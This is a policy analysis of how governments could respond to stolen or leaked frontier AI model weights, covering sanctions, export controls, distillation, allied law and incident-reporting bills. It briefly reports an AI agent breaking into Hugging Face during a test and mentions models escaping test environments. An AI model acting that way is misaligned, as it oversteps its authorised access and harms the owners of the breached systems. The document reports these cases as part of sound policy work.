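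An OFAC listing restricts more than an Entity List entry does. Americans may not deal with a listed person in either direction, and they must freeze any of the person's property they hold. An American cloud company would have to lock a listed customer's account, which an Entity List entry does not require. The freeze also covers companies in which listed persons own 50 percent or more. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would extend the Entity List to such companies in the same way. Foreign banks usually refuse OFAC-listed customers too, because the banks need access to dollars.

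OFAC has used the order against hackers in China, including Zhou Shuai, whom it sanctioned in March 2025 along with the Shanghai cybersecurity company he owned. OFAC does not appear to have used the order over stolen AI technology. Treasury has, however, used IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, through rules in effect since January 2025.

Freezing money does not remove the file, and the law may not let OFAC restrict the file itself. IEEPA exempts informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that Treasury could not sanction parts of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could control them any longer and they were therefore not property. Weights on BitTorrent differ because the developer still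 has legal rights in them, but people who share the file would cite the case. OFAC has a stronger legal basis for listing a person or company than for banning a file.

### The 2022 trade secrets act

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2023, is a sanctions law specifically for stolen trade secrets. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year. The report must name foreign persons who knew, or should have known, that they were engaging in or benefiting from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. It must also name those who gave the thieves significant support, and the directors and chief executives of the companies it names.

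The president must then impose at least 5 of 12 sanctions on each company. They range from a ban on loans of more than $10 million from American banks to a complete freeze on property, and they include placement on the Entity List. He must freeze the assets of individuals and bar them from the country. He can waive any of these sanctions in the national interest if he tells Congress within 15 days. The act expires on 5 January 2030.

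The act covers theft by employees as well as hackers, and it can reach a buyer who never accessed the developer's systems. The president must sanction those he names under the act, but he decides whom to name, so he can avoid the duty by leaving a company out. The government sanctioned nobody under the act for more than three years.

The first case, in February 2026, resembles a sale of stolen weights. Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a broker in St. Petersburg. He received 87 months in prison. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. OFAC listed the same three,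 and four others, under the cyber order. The State Department chose five financial sanctions but not an Entity List designation, which makes sense for a broker that needs payments more than American products. The sanctions make it harder for Operation Zero to get paid, but they do not recover anything it had already sold.

The State Department also used the 2022 act in a case involving AI. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). OFAC put all five on its sanctions list the same day, according to *Минфин США внес в санкционный список пять китайских компаний* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

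The State Department accuses MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and complains that nobody contacted it beforehand (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures" (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

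The sanctions came nearly three and a half years after Ding's last upload and nine months after the verdict. The government could have imposed them sooner, since the act requires a finding by the president, not a conviction. The allegation against MiraclePlus could still influence investors. A company that plans to build a product on stolen weights needs money, and investors with American assets now have a reason to ask where its model came from.

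### Distillation, the nearest live test

A company that distills a model collects its answers without obtaining the weights, so distillation is not weight theft. But the distillation campaigns of the past two years show what the government does when it accuses well-known Chinese companies of taking American AI abilities.

On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. If a provider blocked one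 route, their software switched to another.

The agencies attached no penalties. According to MeriTalk's summary, their three recommendations were that developers detect unusual use, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. By mid-October, BIS had put nobody on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It listed Z.ai and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex for other reasons. There appear to have been no public penalties specifically for distillation by early December.

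Several penalties are under discussion:

- **Sanctions and listings.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that both would be "on the table" when distillation crosses the line into theft of intellectual property. According to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the administration was also considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.
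- **A new law.** The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions under emergency powers and the Commerce blacklist, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described the draft in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved it without objection.
- **Voluntary standards.** A bill introduced on 22 October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on stopping distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* mentions no penalties in it.

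Critics of the Model Theft Act object that it relies on breaches of companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and change often. They would instead require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*).

Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the September accusations, according to the Brazilian report *Tesouro dos EUA sanciona empresas da China sob alegação de crime cibernético* (2026). In April, its embassy in Washington had already called such claims groundless, The Express Tribune (2026)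 reported. At private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

The government's legal case is weak, which partly explains the lack of penalties. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. The Supreme Court read the main hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking a website's terms of use is probably not a crime under that law. Federal trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and the answers a developer sends to customers are hard to call secret. Prosecutors' best argument is that some distillers lied to get their accounts, because trade secret law treats misrepresentation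 as an improper way to acquire a secret. A White House memorandum reported by 何 concedes that the hacking and trade secret laws are inadequate against distillation on this scale.

None of these problems would arise if somebody broke into a server and copied the weights. The thief would have committed a crime, the weights would almost certainly be a trade secret, and the 2022 act would apply to a foreign company that knowingly benefited. So the government's mild response to distillation does not mean that it would respond as mildly to a theft of weights.

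Trade diplomacy could still delay sanctions over stolen weights, as it could delay an Entity List entry. The agencies publicly accused the six companies, in detail, about two months before the American and Chinese presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, and penalties did not quickly follow.

Technical defenses may have had more effect so far. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted distillation attempts. Zhou reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such measures are likely to affect some Chinese companies' next updates.

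### Allied governments

If the stolen copy is on a server in Frankfurt, German officials have direct jurisdiction over it, but export law would give them little help. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list has no entry for model weights. The EU and UK lists largely follow it and do not appear to have one either. The EU's 2025 revision added items for quantum computing and chipmaking, but not weights.

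The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to add model weights to its control list soon, because its members decide by consensus and Russia is a member. Since 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several EU countries have instead adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. They could do the same for weights, but the United States would first have to restore its own control for the others to match.

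European governments have a power similar to an is-informed letter. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation also lets member states control unlisted items for public security reasons. These powers could help stop a German data center from passing the weights on to Russia if the authorities knew they were there.

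The developer might get quicker results by suing. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to let judges order someone who unlawfully holds a trade secret to stop using it and destroy the files that contain it. The American developer could ask a German court for such an order against the data center's customer, and for temporary measures while the case continues. In Britain, the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power. It could apply if a foreign agent stole weights from Google DeepMind in London.

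### China's proposed control on its own models

China has proposed the kind of control that the United States has just removed. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Exporters would need a license for 26 of them and could not export the other 14. The ministries allowed a month for comments.

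According to ChinaTalk (2026), which analyzed the draft, one entry would require a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, along with unpublished technology such as their source code. A model would qualify if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, the same threshold as in ECCN 4E091.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
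- It has "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten on some recognized measure, such as overall performance, safety or how many people use it.

No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have met the first test, as the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the second test, which is based on the number of parameters. This test can cover Chinese models that fall below the computing threshold, because many of them use only a small share of their parameters for each token and so need less computing to train than their size suggests. A company could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The third test is much harder to avoid but much vaguer, because model rankings differ.

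The draft does not cover technology that is already public, including published weights. ChinaTalk points out that companies therefore have a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. In the meantime, exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at companies that publish their weights. The United States has no equivalent record of who sends weights abroad.

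The draft protects Chinese technology, so it would not oblige a Chinese company to return or delete a stolen American model. But the company could need Beijing's permission to publish a fine-tuned copy, if officials treated the copy as Chinese technology, or to publish a model of its own that it had improved with the stolen weights. Beijing would probably refuse if it wanted to keep a powerful model to itself. That would keep the weights away from criminals and terrorists elsewhere, but China could continue to use them.

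## A theft and a leak followed from the first hour

Because nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, these two cases are invented. In one, a foreign intelligence service copies a one-terabyte file of the model's weights and keeps it. In the other, somebody posts the same file on public download sites. Both take place after 19 November 2026, when BIS removed its only control on weights. The developer is a privately held American company that stores the file in Virginia. Its model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and no downloadable model matches it.

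The first step is copying the weights, which takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes for a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The government can't act during that time because nobody has told it about the copying.

### How fast officials have moved before

Most of the later steps have happened before in some form, at very different speeds:

| Step | Real case | How long it took |
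|---|---|---|
| Noticing the copying | Linwei Ding's uploads from Google | 19 months after the first upload |
| Naming the intruder | North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures, 2014 | 25 days after Sony discovered it |
| Naming the intruder | Russia's hack of the software company SolarWinds, 2020 | Four months after it became public |
| Sending a letter | Commerce to Anthropic, June 2026 | Three days after the models' release |
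| Following a letter with a public rule | AI chips, 2022 | Six weeks |
| Publishing a rule drafted in advance | Controls on Russia, February 2022 | The day Russia invaded Ukraine |
| Issuing a denial order | Aeroflot and two other airlines, 2022 | Six weeks after the rule they broke |
| Adding a name to the Entity List | Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | 11 months after Micron sued it |
| Adding a name to the Entity List | Megaspeed, 2026 | 17 months after agents interviewed an executive |

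Commerce moved fastest when it knew whom to write to, or had already written the rule.

Investigators sometimes identify an intruder faster than they did in the Sony case. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that one of its own AI agents had broken in during a test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This case is a poor guide to how quickly investigators could identify a foreign intelligence service, because such a service would not come forward.

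### A foreign service keeps its copy

The thief in this case is a civilian spy agency whose country is not under a US trade embargo, so the license requirement for foreign military intelligence services may not apply. The agency runs the model on two servers it already owns, and later rents more machines through a front company in Malaysia.

| Clock | Who acts, and against whom | What it changes | Basis for the time |
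|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 13 minutes | The agency finishes copying the file | It has the complete weights | Calculated |
| Day 1 | The agency starts the model on its two servers | It can use the model | Assumed |
| Day 30 | The developer finds signs of the copying | An investigation can start | Assumed |
| Day 33 | The developer tells the FBI, which tells Commerce | The government can act | Assumed |
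| Day 36 | BIS writes to the developer and to foreign customers that lawfully hold a copy | They need a license to pass on their copies | Documented speed (Anthropic) |
| Day 60 | The front company rents 400 H100 chips | The agency can run 25 more copies of the model | Assumed |
| Day 75 | BIS publishes a temporary 0E521 entry for the model | New transfers need a license, except to Canada | Documented speed (AI chips) |
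| Day 93 | Investigators identify the agency and its front company | BIS has a name | Assumed, between Sony and SolarWinds |
| Day 96 | BIS writes to the front company's known chip suppliers | Those suppliers need a license | Documented speed (Anthropic) |
| Day 123 | BIS adds the front company to the Entity List | Every supplier needs a license | Documented deadline of 30 days for a vote |
| Day 165 | BIS issues a denial order, if the company keeps trying to get chips | Others may no longer take the file from it | Documented speed (airlines) |

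Detection would probably take longer than the 30 days assumed. If the developer took as long to detect the theft as Google did with Ding, the Entity List entry would come about 22 months after the theft. If the developer noticed on day 30 but the listing took as long as Megaspeed's, the entry would come after about 20 months. By then the stolen model would probably have lost its lead over open models.

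The three days before the developer calls the FBI are also a guess, because no American law clearly requires the call. The developer might wait because its engineers aren't sure the whole file was taken, or because it fears losing customers. It may also fear a response like the one in June, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's newest models over a much smaller problem.

From day 33 to day 75, the government knows about the theft, but no export control on the weights is in force. If the agency passes the file to a friendly company in Dubai during those six weeks, the transfer may not break any export rule. BIS might also delay the entry to avoid warning the agency, which would lengthen the gap.

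Until day 60, when the front company rents chips, the agency does not depend on anyone BIS can write to. By day 96 the agency's own two servers could have produced up to 22 billion tokens, if they ran nonstop at their theoretical maximum with 50 conversations at once. That is enough to search a great deal of software for flaws. The listing on day 123 limits how far the agency can expand beyond its 25 rented copies but does not end the rental. Malaysia might still advise its data centers to drop the front company, as it said it would with Megaspeed.

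### The file appears on download sites

In this case somebody whom nobody can identify uploads the file to two American hosting sites and shares it over BitTorrent.

| Clock | Who acts, and against whom | What it changes | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 13 minutes | The first people with gigabit connections finish downloading | Copies exist that the uploader can't delete | Calculated |
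| Hour 6 | The developer confirms that the file is real, sends takedown notices to the hosting sites and calls the government | The sites know what they are hosting | Assumed |
| Hour 12 | The hosting sites remove the file | Most casual users can't find it | Assumed |
| Day 3 | BIS writes to hosting sites and large American cloud companies | Reluctant sites have a legal reason to remove copies, and cloud companies may need a license to serve certain customers | Documented speed (Anthropic) |
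| Days 7 to 10 | Programmers release quantized and fine-tuned versions | Searches for the original's digital fingerprint miss them | Documented speed (LLaMA) |
| Week 6 | BIS publishes a 0E521 entry and an exception for stolen weights to the published exclusion | American companies must treat the file as controlled | Documented speed for a rule (AI chips) |

Detecting a leak takes only hours, and reporting it to the government hardly matters because officials can read about it in the news. The response stalls because so many people have the file. The table has no row for the Entity List because BIS can't list thousands of strangers, and the few dangerous ones will be hard to identify.

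Because the file is larger, the government has slightly more time than Meta had. At two bytes per parameter, all four LLaMA models together took up about 235 gigabytes, and the smallest, which people first ran on laptops, took up 14. If everyone who has the complete one-terabyte file sends one copy at a time over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, each copy takes about 22 hours, so one copy becomes about 9 after three days and 190 after a week. With gigabit connections, the number doubles every 2 hours and 13 minutes and reaches about 1,800 within a day.

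Real sharing over BitTorrent can be faster because people pass on pieces before they have the whole file. But a large hosting site can serve thousands of people at once, so these sites matter more than BitTorrent in the first hours. Removing the file from these sites at hour 2 instead of hour 12 could prevent many copies, while a rule published in week 6 prevents few.

The developer could also help defenders by giving software companies free use of the model on its own servers from the first day, so that they can find flaws in their software before attackers do. Lau and colleagues report that the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate work on security flaws that AI discovers. Gold Eagle could pass the findings to the companies that have to fix them. Free access would work only if BIS left remote use of the model alone, which it did not do in June.

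### Who has to report a theft

According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, no broad federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous incidents. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. The Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security, and the delay could keep the filing from alerting the thief. Defense contractors must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about intrusions that affect certain defense information, which would rarely include a commercial model's weights.

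California, New York and Illinois come closer. They require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", and each definition mentions the exfiltration of weights. But the theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to Mayer Brown (2025) on California's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same words. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

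A secret theft may hurt nobody for months, so the developer in the spy agency case would owe these states no report on day 30. The states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the theft would first have to meet the definition of an incident. If someone did get hurt later, the developer would have to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

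The reporting commitment is clearer in Europe, where signatories to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI report incidents to the EU's AI Office by fixed deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also sets a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The AI Office has no evident duty to pass reports on to BIS, so it could learn of the theft of an American model before the US government does.

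Members of Congress have proposed two federal duties that would cover a theft even if nobody is hurt:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. The definition of a critical safety incident in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes unauthorized access to weights and leaves out the words about death and injury. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The deadline would be 72 hours, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.
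- **The AI Incident Reporting Act.** Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in June with the support of two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. Developers would report the theft of weights to the Commerce Secretary within seven days of discovering it, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The text from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers some near misses, in which only luck prevented the harm.

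Both bills would send the report to the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. Neither would shorten the 30 days before the developer notices the theft, and their deadlines differ by only four days. Their main benefit is that the department would get a report at all. Moran's coverage of near misses could help more than the shorter deadline, because a failed theft from one developer can warn the others.

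One objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it covers too much. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment, so the department might receive many reports of misbehaving models and take longer to notice a theft. States' rights are a more serious obstacle. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan's plan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. On theft of weights, though, the federal duty would be stronger than the states'.

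In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the pieces of his package for a floor vote in December. President Trump has dismissed calls for strong AI regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against rushing it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make reporting voluntary. That bill might pass more easily, but a developer could choose not to report.

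Some of these bills would also give the government emergency powers over developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu complains that Commerce had to make awkward use of an export law in June, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). These powers would have fit the dispute over Fable 5, but they would not affect a copy on someone else's computer.

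### What officials could prepare

No American agency appears to have published a response plan for stolen weights. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered a case in which a foreign power steals a model that its developer had planned to stop improving until better safeguards were ready. They concluded that the government has "few options" once weights have spread, and that most preparation should go into prevention. They still recommended written plans with triggers, a hotline staffed by AI security experts, and regular drills. Their pessimism is justified for the file itself, but a faster response could still limit how many chips the thief gets and how many people download a leak.

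BIS could write the 0E521 entry and the exception for stolen weights now, leaving the model's description blank, and get the Defense and State Departments to agree in advance. This could bring the entry forward from day 75 to about day 36 in the spy agency case, and the rule forward from week 6 to day 3 after a leak, before programmers release altered versions. The best evidence that advance drafting works is BIS's controls on Russia, which took effect the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

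A rule drafted in advance but issued after a theft would not make the theft itself an export violation, because the control must already be in force. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq suggests a standing control, in which BIS could use the 0Y521 series to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that developers know whether their models are affected. A standing entry would need renewal each year and would create paperwork for developers who have done nothing wrong. An unpublished draft would create no paperwork for them, but officials might use it for a lesser problem, and nobody outside the government could point out its mistakes before it was issued.

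NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights in 2024 but recommended that the government stay able to respond quickly if the risks grew. A control that is already drafted would fit that advice, and it need not affect developers who publish their own models.

**Contacts at cloud and hosting companies.** A call to the right person on a Saturday night could save several of the 12 hours between posting and removal. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for how AI companies respond to incidents, describes a hypothetical hack in which the head of security shuts a model down at dawn while the chief executive is asleep. The security team's playbook allows this, and the team then alerts agreed contacts in government and at the companies that supply its computers. Hosting companies could give their night staff similar authority, within limits, to remove a file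 at a developer's request.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for exercises that simulate the theft of a model and for standard playbooks for developers, the companies that use their models, and regulators. The government already has parts of this. The executive order of 2 June 2026 created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the administration's AI plan provides for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, all of it voluntary, according to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*.

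Companies may hesitate to share information about thefts with competitors or with a department that can penalize them. The draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share such information from some liability and antitrust claims, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Hosting sites may also remove lawful files by mistake, so they need a quick way to restore them.

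**Security conditions on copies held abroad.** BIS could bring back the conditions it attached to weights abroad in January 2025 and add a duty to report theft within, say, 24 hours. A thief held to the old limit on data rates would need at least six months to copy the one-terabyte file, instead of 2 hours and 13 minutes, which would give the company more time to notice. The conditions would again cost developers money and would not protect the copy in Virginia.

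State laws do cover domestic copies, but they require little. New York and Illinois make large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and let the developers decide what security is adequate. Wasil and colleagues go much further, suggesting that the government might require the most powerful models to be developed in a secure national laboratory, with security clearances and isolated networks. That would probably do more against a spy agency than any export rule, but it would largely end private development at the frontier.

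In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against distillation, and Congress could extend its procedure to stolen weights. Commerce would assess which foreign companies were responsible, the End-User Review Committee would vote on adding them and their affiliates to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Just Security published a related proposal to respond in stages, first with the Entity List and then with sanctions. A deadline for the assessment would address the delay that let Megaspeed stay off the list for 17 months. The review committee could still vote no, and an administration in the middle of trade talks might resent having to hold the vote.

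**Agreement with allies.** If the stolen file reaches Frankfurt, Germany needs a rule already in place to act on the day it learns of the theft. The United States and its allies negotiated their controls on Russia for weeks before the invasion, and more than 30 countries adopted similar ones. They could likewise agree in advance on a common control-list entry for stolen weights and promise to share reports of theft, including those the AI Office receives under the European code.

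Britain would have to write some of its rules first. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous systems and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in British regulation. Allies may also hesitate to sign up to an American control that BIS has already adopted and then dropped.
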